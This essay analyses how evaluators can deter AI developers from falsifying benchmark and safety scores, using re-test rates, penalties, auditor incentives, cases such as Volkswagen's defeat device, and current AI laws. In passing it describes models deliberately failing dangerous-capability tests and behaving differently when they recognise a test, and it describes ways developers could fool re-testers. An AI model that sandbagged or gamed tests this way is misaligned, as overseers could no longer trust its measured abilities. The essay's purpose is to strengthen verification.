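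(The cost term has the opposite sign in the paper, but this version follows from the paper's payoff formulas.) With a $10m gain, a $50m penalty and an extra cost of $2m, a 13% chance of detection is enough. Without the penalty, the chance of detection would have to be 80%. In the paper, the checker also rejects anything it cannot verify. An AI evaluator could refuse to list a score if the developer has not supplied the settings needed to repeat the test.

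### Where they conflict

In some models, the largest available penalty is best. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) explains that nobody lies under well-designed rules, so nobody is penalized and a harsher penalty does no harm. This reasoning assumes that a check never flags an honest report. If 5% of re-tests do, everyone penalized under those rules is honest.

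A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator re-tests just often enough to deter lying, and wants to minimise the cost of re-tests plus the burden of risk on honest developers. The first cost shrinks as the penalty grows, and the second increases. If a re-test costs *K* and a developer has wealth *W*, a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk (logarithmic utility) gives a best penalty of about

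*F* = √(2*WK*/*α*).

For a $50,000 re-test and a $1bn company, the formula gives $45m when the false alarm rate *α* is 5% and $224m when it is 0.2%. An evaluator that wants to use larger fines should therefore reduce its false alarms first. For a start-up worth $20m, the formula gives $6m when *α* is 5%, which is too little to deter a lie worth $10m even if the evaluator re-tests every report.

The calculation leaves out the other conflict, which is that a larger penalty gives a liar more reason to conceal the lie. Kephart and Conitzer, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, count concealment as part of the cost of a false report, which may include the effort needed to look exactly like someone who reports the same thing honestly. These costs also affect whether an evaluator should insist on honest reports.

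### Whether the rules should insist on honesty

The cutoff and linear rules make honesty a developer's best strategy. A raised pass mark instead relies on the developers of good models faking a few points to pass, which the penalties deter other developers from doing. An evaluator that insists on honesty may therefore sort developers less well.

The revelation principle normally rules out such a loss. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Reporting Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2016) studies when the principle still holds if lying costs money. Kephart's thesis, *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (2017), extends that work and gives a simple case where the principle fails.

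Pam wants to sell Beth a crate of produce, and the sale is worth 20 to her. Beth wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce, but she can judge it only by its appearance. Pam can pay 10 for dyes and scents that make decent produce look fresh or rotten produce look decent, or 30 to make rotten produce look fresh. If Beth accepts everything that looks at least decent, Pam will disguise a rotten crate for 10 and sell it. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam will pay 10 to make a decent crate look fresh but won't pay 30 to do the same for a rotten one. Beth then gets exactly what she wants, but only because Pam disguises the decent crates. Beth can't get this result from any rule that leaves Pam content to show every crate as it is.

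The important feature is that one large lie costs more than two smaller ones. Let *c*(*a*, *x*) be the cost of making a model with a true score of *a* appear to score *x*. If the evaluator can pay or charge developers, it loses nothing by insisting on honesty as long as, for all scores *a*, *b* and *x*,

*c*(*a*, *x*) ≤ *c*(*a*, *b*) + *c*(*b*, *x*).

This is the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the crate, the direct route from rotten to fresh costs 30 and the detour through decent costs 20. (The condition can fail harmlessly if the developer with score *b* could never pass for the one with score *a* at any price, but a model can nearly always do worse on purpose.)

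When the condition holds, the evaluator can charge an honest developer whatever it would otherwise have spent on faking. In the earlier example, the standard was 75%, approval was worth $10m and each faked point cost $1m, so the best pass mark was 85%. The evaluator could instead ask for true scores and charge $9m at 76%, $5m at 80% and nothing at 85% or above. The developer of a 74% model that claims 80% would spend $6m on faking and $5m on the fee, which is more than approval is worth. The same models are approved at the same cost to their developers, but the published scores are true and the money goes to the evaluator instead of being wasted on faking. Lovén and Tarkoma's charge for approval restores honest reporting in the same way.

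Fees work less well if each extra point costs more to fake than the last. Suppose faking *d* points costs $0.2m × *d*². With a pass mark of about 82%, only models above 75% pass, and the developer of an 80% model spends only about $0.9m on faking. The evaluator could get the same approvals from honest reports, but only by charging every approved developer $10m, which is everything they would gain from approval. A lower fee would attract developers just below 75%, who could exaggerate slightly at almost no cost. A fee that fell as the reported score rose would also tempt developers to exaggerate, since small exaggerations cost so little.

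Whether the triangle inequality holds therefore depends on how a developer falsifies its results. It holds if the developer secretly connects testers to a stronger model, because most of the work is done once, but not if the developer tunes the model by hand and each point takes more work than the last.

The conditions are stricter if the evaluator can't charge fees. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) considers the case where every lie is either free or impossible and everyone wants the same outcomes. The revelation principle then holds only if the possible lies are transitive, meaning that anyone who can pass for *b* can also pass for anyone *b* can pass for. Perez-Richet and Skreta likewise find that failures of the principle arise from whom the imitated people could themselves imitate.

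A re-test with a tolerance breaks this condition. If it allows gaps of up to 3 points, developers can report a 72% model as 75% and a 75% model as 78%, but not a 72% model as 78%. An evaluator that wants to approve only models at 75% or more can't approve reports of 75%, because developers with 72% models would make the same report. It can instead set the pass mark at 78% and let developers whose models score between 75% and 78% exaggerate to reach it. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer prove that finding the best rule in such cases is NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to stay fast as the number of possible types grows. The best rule is easy to find, however, when scores are on a single scale with one pass mark.

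This also shows how far an evaluator can punish falsification when its pass mark relies on it. If the evaluator fines developers for the three points that the pass mark assumes they will add, some good developers will stop adding them and fail. It should therefore penalise only gaps larger than the tolerance. It should also publish the re-test score, where there is one, so that customers do not mistake a passing score of 78% for an accurate measurement.

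When the rules allow several stable outcomes, the principle also depends on which one the designer assumes people will settle on. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that the principle holds in every setting only if the designer assumes it will be the one the designer likes best. In Das and colleagues' model, the designer does almost as well when planning for the worst outcome, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

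### Tests that a developer can fail on purpose

In the models above, a developer spends resources to look better than it is. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies imperfect tests that people cannot cheat on but can deliberately fail. The evaluator hears the developer's claim and then chooses a pass-or-fail test. The developer decides whether to try, and the evaluator sees only the result. The revelation principle holds here, so the evaluator can consider only rules under which developers report truthfully and do their best. It must commit to those rules before it hears the claim. *Coarse Screening* (2026) notes the same requirement in a similar model, where a seller investigates a buyer's report.

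Ball and Kattwinkel give an example in which some people can pass a test and others cannot. The organiser can reserve a prize for those who can pass, but not for those who can't, because anyone can fail on purpose. A regulator faces the same problem when it allows a model to be released with fewer safeguards because the model failed a test of weapons knowledge. More re-tests of the same kind won't help the regulator, which needs a test on which the model or its developer cannot easily hold back, such as one given after the model has had extra training.

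They also warn against treating the detection rate as fixed for each developer. Whether a 75% model can pass for an 80% model depends on which test the evaluator gives developers that claim 80%. The ideal test for a given claim is one on which honest claimants do best relative to everyone else. If every claim has such a test, the evaluator loses nothing by always using it. Sometimes a claim has no ideal test, because one test is better at exposing small lies and another at exposing large ones.

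Erlanson and Kleiner instead study a group decision in which several people with private information are for or against a new policy. The decision-maker can check their claims at a cost but cannot pay or fine them. When checks always reveal the truth, the decision-maker's best rule gives everyone a basic vote and lets people claim more weight by reporting strong evidence. Under this rule, the decision-maker discounts those claims by the cost of checking them and checks only the ones that change the decision. This is a reason for an AI evaluator to first re-test the reports that would move a model across a safety threshold.

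The result changes when checks can miss lies. In Erlanson and Kleiner's version, a check exposes a lie with probability *p* and otherwise seems to confirm it, and repeating the check reveals nothing new. The decision-maker then sometimes has to check claims that do not change the decision. Without these checks, a developer with a weak model would risk nothing by exaggerating, because being caught would only lead to the rejection it would have got anyway.

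The effect of any report is also limited, because no one's chance of getting their preferred outcome can be more than 1/(1 − *p*) times the lowest chance anyone has. With *p* at 0.6, the multiple is 2.5. If the weakest models have a 20% chance of approval, no report can raise a model's chance above 50%, even though the evaluator re-tests every report.

A modest fine removes this limit. Suppose approval is worth $10m and the evaluator approves every strong report that survives its re-test. A liar has a 40% chance of escaping detection, so lying is worth $4m on average, compared with $2m for honesty. A fine of $3.3m makes up the difference. The fine works only when combined with re-tests, and even re-testing every report would not be enough without it.

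### A two-stage re-test

The evaluator can keep false alarms rare without a long re-test of every report it picks. It can use a short re-test to clear most honest reports and spend its effort on the rest. For the developer that reports 80% for a 75% model, the protocol could go as follows:

1. The developer commits to its report, its settings and the fingerprint of its model.
2. A public lottery picks a third of all reports.
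3. The evaluator asks each of those models 100 new questions. It clears any that score at least 76.6% and flags the others, which include 20% of the honest reports and 65% of the false ones.
4. An independent tester asks the flagged models 1,000 different questions and flags any that score below 77.1%. This happens to 1% of the honest reports that get this far and 93% of the false ones.
5. The evaluator imposes the $50m penalty only if both re-tests flag the report.

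The chance that both re-tests flag an honest report is 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. For a false report it is 65% of 93%, or about 60%. An honest report needs 100 questions in the first stage and has a one-in-five chance of needing another 1,000, so it takes 300 on average. The table compares this with single re-tests when all the reports are honest and the evaluator re-tests just enough to deter the $10m lie:

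| Re-test | *α* | *β* | Reports to re-test | Questions per 1,000 reports | Average fines per honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions | 0.2% | 25% | 79% | 237,000 | $0.08m |
| 500 questions | 5% | 86% | 25% | 124,000 | $0.62m |
| 1,000 questions | 1% | 93% | 22% | 217,000 | $0.11m |
| Two stages | 0.2% | 60% | 33% | 100,000 | $0.03m |

Out of 1,000 honest reports, the evaluator re-tests about 330 and sends 66 to the second stage. On average, fewer than one leads to a fine, compared with about 12 under the single 500-question re-test.

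The two-stage re-test is slightly worse at catching large lies. If a developer claims 80% for a 65% model, two stages catch it about 99% of the time, while the single 300-question re-test catches it about 99.9% of the time. By Ball and Kattwinkel's strict standard, neither test is therefore better than the other for a claim of 80%. In practice, this slight loss matters far less than the large improvement in catching small lies.

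More seriously, the 0.2% figure assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. Suppose both testers use the same faulty host, which fails one request in twenty, and mark the failures as wrong answers. The two stages together then flag an honestly reported score of 80% about 44% of the time. If only the first tester uses that host, the rate is 0.6%. Erlanson and Kleiner's assumption that a repeated check reveals nothing new is reasonable for two testers who share the same software and host. The second tester should therefore follow the developer's stated settings but set everything up separately.

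A developer can also hide a lie by fooling only the short first re-test. If it connects the first tester to a model that really scores 80%, it usually passes and avoids the second re-test, so the detection rate falls from 60% to 19%. The evaluator should therefore make the first re-test harder to recognise than the second, for example by buying access as an ordinary customer.

### Appeals

A developer that both re-tests have flagged could appeal and get a third re-test on another 1,000 new questions. An honest developer would win 99% of the time, which would reduce the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.002%. A liar would win about 7% of the time, so the detection rate would fall from 60% to 56% and the evaluator would have to re-test 35% of reports instead of 33%.

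If appeals are free, every liar will appeal. Requiring a deposit, which the developer forfeits if the appeal fails, would discourage this. A liar has a 7% chance of saving $50m, worth about $3.3m, and a 93% chance of losing the deposit. A $4m deposit is enough to deter a liar, while an honest developer is almost certain to get the money back. However, a small company may not have $4m available, so the evaluator might have to collect from the loser after the appeal instead.

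A third re-test doesn't help an honest developer if a difference in settings caused the first two failures. Such a developer needs someone to examine how the testers ran the model. This kind of appeal weakens deterrence more, because liars can also blame the settings. If it cleared 90% of the honest developers and 20% of the liars who appealed, the evaluator would have to re-test 41% of reports. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would require anyone who publishes a safety claim to disclose any special access or private testing software that outsiders lack. If developers had to disclose this when they report, honest confusion would be less likely and excuses would be harder to invent.

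### Graduated penalties

The evaluator would do better to keep the first flag confidential than to attach a small penalty to it, such as suspending the score from a leaderboard until the second re-test. If a suspension costs a developer $1m, this penalty raises the average cost to honest developers from $0.03m to $0.10m per report, because it falls on 20% of the honest developers in the lottery. It saves the evaluator about half a percentage point of re-testing.

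Penalties can also grow with the gain. Das and colleagues mention that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, while Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus up to $100. With the two-stage re-test, a fine of five times the gain deters the five-point lie at a re-test share of one third, whatever the lie is worth. A fine of the gain plus $40m also deters the lie when it is worth $10m. But if the same five points were worth $100m to a leading developer, the fine would be $140m, and even re-testing every report would not deter the lie. Setting a fine as a multiple of the gain requires measuring the gain, which is harder for a benchmark score than for an exporter's turnover because no accounts show what five points earned.

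Repetition is easier to observe. Suppose a developer submits 20 reports a year. If all are honest, it has about a 1.3% chance of at least one confirmed flag and less than a 0.01% chance of two. If all 20 are false, its chance of two or more is 93%. A severe penalty for the second flag would therefore rarely hit an honest developer, unless the same fault in its setup caused both. But if the first penalty is mild, any developer can lie once at little expected cost. A first fine of $10m would cost it only about $2m on average for one false report, and the harsher second penalty would not deter a company that expects to need just one impressive score, for example to raise money.

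### Leniency for self-correction

Some developers discover after reporting that their score is wrong. If admitting the error brings the full $50m penalty, a developer that made an honest mistake does better to keep quiet, since silence costs it about $10m on average. Customers then go on using the wrong score. The evaluator can avoid this by letting developers correct their reports before the lottery without a fine.

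The deadline for free corrections must fall before the draw. Otherwise, a liar would wait to see whether the evaluator picked its report. It would keep the $10m two times out of three and withdraw the claim the third time, so lying would cost it nothing. After the draw, the evaluator can still offer a limited discount. A liar whose report has been drawn expects to lose about $30m if the re-test goes ahead, so the evaluator can charge $30m for a correction instead of $50m and deter lying just as well. The evaluator then avoids a re-test, and customers learn the true score for certain instead of with a 60% probability.

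A developer that has already profited from a false score should pay something even if it corrects the score early. Half of a false score's value may come from publicity in the week the model is launched. A developer could then lie, collect $5m and correct the report the day before the draw. The evaluator could prevent this by holding the draw before the launch. It could instead charge for whatever the correction cannot undo, but it would then have to measure the developer's gain. Free corrections also give developers less reason to check their results before reporting them. The evaluator could limit this by publishing how often each developer corrects its scores, although developers worried about their record may then leave some mistakes uncorrected.

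## Whether the re-tester reports truthfully, and evidence from other industries

The two-stage re-test catches about 60% of the false reports it checks, provided both testers report what they find. But in many industries the company under test chooses and pays the tester, so a tester that reports bad results may lose next year's contract.

### What an honest tester stands to lose

Suppose a developer hires its own tester, which expects $1m in profit from future work for that developer. If the developer would switch testers after a failed re-test, reporting a failure would cost the tester $1m. The evaluator can deter a false pass in the same way as a false report, by repeating some of the tester's work and penalising misreporting. If the evaluator back-checks 20% of re-tests and makes the usual mistakes (*β* = 0.8, *α* = 0.05), the penalty has to be at least $6.7m. A small testing firm may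 not have that much, although losing its licence might cost a busy firm about the same.

If the evaluator chooses and pays the tester instead, the tester no longer has a contract with the developer to protect. The developer could still offer a bribe, and might pay almost $50m to escape a $50m penalty. At the same back-check rate, deterring the tester from accepting would take a penalty of about $333m. A larger penalty for developers therefore gives them more reason to bribe testers, just as it gives them more reason to conceal. But bribery is a crime that both sides have to keep secret, so it is much riskier than choosing a lenient firm.

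Some testers depend on developers for access rather than money. A research group that wants to study the next model before its release may go easy on a developer that could turn it away. Public funding doesn't remove this incentive, so the evaluator would need the power to make developers give access to whichever tester it sends.

A tester can also mislead by doing too little. Copying the developer's 80% takes much less work than asking 1,000 new questions and checking the records for cheating, and if the developer's report is honest, nobody will notice the difference.

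A tester that passes every report never catches a lie or raises a false alarm, so its re-tests deter nobody. If half of testers do this, the evaluator has to re-test 53% of reports instead of 27% to deter the $10m lie.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic nevertheless argued in 2023 that private firms should do most of the checking. They said that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to the public. In their scheme, the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of achieving those outcomes.

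Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has a similar proposal. The government would set safety standards and license independent verification organisations. A developer could choose to have one of them certify its models, and would get partial protection from some lawsuits in return. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical findings from political decisions about what to do with them. It would also give verifiers a commercial reason to improve the science of testing.

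Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that verifiers would compete on speed and price instead. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one agency's staff doubted that a package deserved the top rating. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for bad ratings was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that insisted on accuracy would have lost its customers long before any penalty reached its competitors.

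Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a licence would be much stronger. Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, did lose their clients, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers may not insist on strict verifiers either. Someone buying a building wants it to be safe from fire, but a company buying an AI model might prefer one from a leniently verified developer, because much of the possible harm would fall on others. Scholl also points out that Hadfield and Clark's version would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while Fathom's would not. Fathom's verifiers could only withdraw certification, and they would lose their own income by doing so.

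Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl replies that it would also end the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems too strong, because the evaluator could give more work or higher pay to the most accurate verifiers, who would then compete on accuracy instead of for clients. But the evaluator would need to be able to measure accuracy soon after the test. It can repeat a test of coding ability within days, but may need years to find out that a verifier was wrong to call a catastrophe unlikely. Private verifiers therefore look better suited to checking reported scores than to judging whether a model is safe overall.

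### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep testers honest comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But there was little oversight, and plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

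Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reformed system with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have these audits in two industrial regions. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

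- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

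Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks on plants under the old system, which showed how bad it was. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were above it. Many auditors apparently invented readings that were just low enough. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

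| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the new system.

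These figures also roughly show how much deterrence the old system lost. The back-checks found about 44% of readings above the limit and auditors reported about 16%, which means auditors disclosed roughly 35% of violations. With the same pollution levels, auditors under the new system would have disclosed about 88%. If AI testers disclosed only 35% of the false reports they found, and wrongly flagged honest reports less often in the same proportion, the evaluator in the running example would have to re-test 76% of reports, compared with 30% if they disclosed 88%.

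Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A handful of extreme readings account for some of the average fall, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

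Honest audits posed the greatest risk to the plants that polluted most. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. More truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the pollution they revealed.

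### Which of the reforms did the work

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks would do little to stop auditors from building a reputation for leniency. Auditors could also keep the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked them.

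When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check on one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

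For AI testing, the result is good evidence that the same firm will report differently under different incentives, but the 80% figure is much less likely to apply. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, depending on the year, 34 or 42 audit firms. Only a few companies build the largest AI models, and few testers can run the hardest tests on them. If only three testers are qualified, random assignment will give a developer the same one a third of the time on average, so both can expect to deal with each other again. A large AI developer can also offer a tester far more than a textile factory could.

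One advantage of small numbers is that an evaluator could back-check every important re-test instead of a fifth of them. The back-checkers would still need to have no ties to the testers or the developers. In Gujarat, the colleges never audited the plants in the sample themselves, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might still have begun colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

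### Fixed back-checks or informed judgment

Someone also has to decide which re-tests to back-check. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two approaches from American accounting. Auditors of public companies mostly reviewed each other's work until 2002, when a public inspectorate took over. In the paper's model, a peer reviewer has the expertise to guess which audits are bad but can't commit in advance to how thoroughly it will check, while the inspectorate can commit but lacks that expertise.

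They prove that informed judgment is better only if the reviewer's information is good enough. Suppose that half of the companies are unsound and that the model's two incentive terms (the auditor's incentive to work and the reviewer's incentive to check) are both 0.8, where the maximum is just under 1. With no inside information and no commitment, 27% of all audits wrongly pass an unsound company undetected. Commitment reduces this to 21%, and perfect information to 7%. A reviewer that learns the truth 27% of the time, and otherwise knows nothing, does as well on this measure as the inspectorate.

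Committing to checks in advance becomes relatively more attractive when they are expensive, because a reviewer that decides afterwards will be reluctant to pay for one. Back-checks on large AI models are likely to be expensive, which favours a fixed quota. But an evaluator whose staff read the test records may learn a lot about which testers cut corners, and it can reserve some extra checks for those testers. The auditing model doesn't cover corruption, because its auditors may be lazy but always report what they find.

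### Threatening an audit in Denmark

While the Gujarat back-checks put pressure on testers, a Danish experiment by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, published in 2011, put it directly on the people making the reports. They followed a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers in 2007 and 2008, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited half of the sample and did not audit the other half. In the second year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that there was a 50% chance.

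Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that employers and banks also reported, where there was already little evasion. According to NBER's summary, the letters brought in substantial revenue, but Denmark's low rate of evasion is due more to this outside reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

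This evidence suggests that an AI evaluator should tell developers what share of results it will re-test, because announcing a high share can change reports before anyone runs a re-test, as the theory predicts. It also suggests that threats matter most for results that only the developer can see, such as private tests of dangerous abilities. When outsiders routinely run the same test on a model that anyone can download, a false score already stands out.

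We can learn much less about AI from the size of the effect. The letters went to individual employees, who mostly had modest sums at stake and no legal department. A large developer also deals with the same evaluator every few months, so an empty threat would soon stop working. There are too few large developers for an evaluator to run a similar experiment on them.

### How a different test exposed Volkswagen

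A defeat device will fool even an honest tester who only repeats the official test. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised that they couldn't meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and still attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test from its published pattern of speeds and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of NOx. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

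The discovery of the cheating began when researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. The work was cheap, with a project award of about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported that, on the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both passed the official test in a California laboratory, at about half and just over a third of the limit. The report didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both cars as Volkswagens.

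The road tests alone did not prove that anyone had cheated. The third car mostly met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads, so a large gap could have an innocent explanation. The second Volkswagen also met the limit on flat highway with cruise control on, so it might have passed a shorter or less varied road test. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

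Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty. For over 18 months it gave regulators test results and explanations that pointed to mechanical faults. The regulators kept asking more specific questions and tested the cars themselves. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that in September 2015 the company admitted using the software, after the regulators demanded an explanation. An AI developer could similarly blame a difference in settings.

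Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8bn criminal fine and $1.5bn in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7bn over the cars and the environmental damage. The total comes to about $34,000 a car. If cheating had earned the company $2,000 a car, a 6% chance of losing that much would have been enough to make it unprofitable on average. Those responsible must have expected a much smaller penalty or thought they were very unlikely to get caught. The second is easy to believe, because the official test was public and their software got the cars through it every time.

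The regulators changed their testing quickly. A week after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen, Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned all carmakers that the agency might add tests under any conditions a driver could reasonably meet in normal use. The letter did not say what those tests would be, but it reminded carmakers that they had to supply production cars on request. Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA requires the company to test its own cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

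The Volkswagen case probably applies to large AI developers better than the other two. Volkswagen was a huge company with a great deal to gain, and AI models, like its cars, can behave differently when they recognise a test. For AI, the equivalent of a road test is a re-test through an ordinary customer account, using realistic tasks. This would not measure dangerous abilities hidden by safeguards, so the evaluator would still need special access from the developer to test those.

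Evidence about AI models is also easier to lose than evidence about cars. In 2014 Volkswagen made its software better at recognising an emissions test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, and installed it in existing cars under the pretence of a routine update. Investigators could still examine the cars because their owners had them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight and leave nothing for outsiders to inspect, unless it is required to keep a copy of every version it reports on.

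## Penalties and re-tests that AI developers face today

Three American states have passed laws against false safety claims by AI developers, but none can fine a developer more than $3m per violation. By comparison, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests cost it about $20bn in fines and settlements in the United States alone. The European Union can fine AI developers far more than the states can, but neither its law nor theirs requires anyone to re-run a set share of tests.

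### What counts as a false statement

California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500m, must also publish a safety framework that describes how they will assess and limit these risks, and they may not make false statements about whether they follow it.

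The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn in damage. The model also has to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. A developer that reports 80% on an ordinary coding test when its model scored 75% therefore doesn't break this rule. One that reports 60% instead of 75% on a test of weapons knowledge might, if the difference is "material", a term the law does not define. The word "misleading" probably also covers some accurate figures, such as a low weapons score that the developer got by choosing a weak scaffold.

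SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This should protect a developer whose honest score was off by chance, but it may not protect one that believed a result no careful tester would have accepted. The exemption reduces false alarms, but it also makes a gap between the report and a re-test insufficient to win a case. Suppose it protected every honest developer and half of the liars that a re-test flags. With the usual imperfect re-test, a $1m penalty would then deter lies worth up to $0.4m, compared with $0.75m without the exemption, even if someone re-tested every report.

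The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the clause that sets the fine mentions only large ones. A start-up with $400m in revenue could break the ban without risking the fine.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, including the exemption and the gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was signed in July 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 California's law is the only one of the three in force.

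The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no similar ban on false public statements about risk. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for breaking its duties under the act, for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, or for refusing access to the model. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate serious risks. It may request access through an API or to the source code. Of the four laws, only this one gives an authority the power to test a model.

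| Law | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1m per violation | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, as adopted | August 2026 for these fines | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | AI Office may test models |

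The state laws could still lose force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed a 2025 executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. But the states are preparing to enforce their laws. New York has opened a registration portal for developers, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

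### The caps against what a lie could earn

Legislators first proposed much larger penalties. During drafting, California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10m and added the good-faith exemption, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives New York's original limits as $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. The original New York bill would also have required a third party to review developers' safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law does not require this.

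These cuts weaken deterrence. Under the condition *s*(*β* − *α*)*F* ≥ *G*, re-testing 44% of reports with the usual imperfect re-test could have deterred a repeat offender from a lie worth $10m when New York's limit was the original $30m. With a $3m limit, even re-testing every report would not be enough.

A developer could face all three state penalties for the same statement, because each law applies in addition to the others. The combined maximum would be $3m for a first violation and $7m for a later one. The table compares these sums with Anthropic's revenue, which was $17bn in the third quarter of 2026 according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing, or about $7.7m an hour.

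| Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred if every report is re-tested | If 27% are re-tested | Time Anthropic takes to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (California) | $0.75m | $0.2m | 8 minutes |
| $3m (New York or Illinois, later violation) | $2.25m | $0.6m | 23 minutes |
| $7m (all three, later violation) | $5.25m | $1.4m | 55 minutes |
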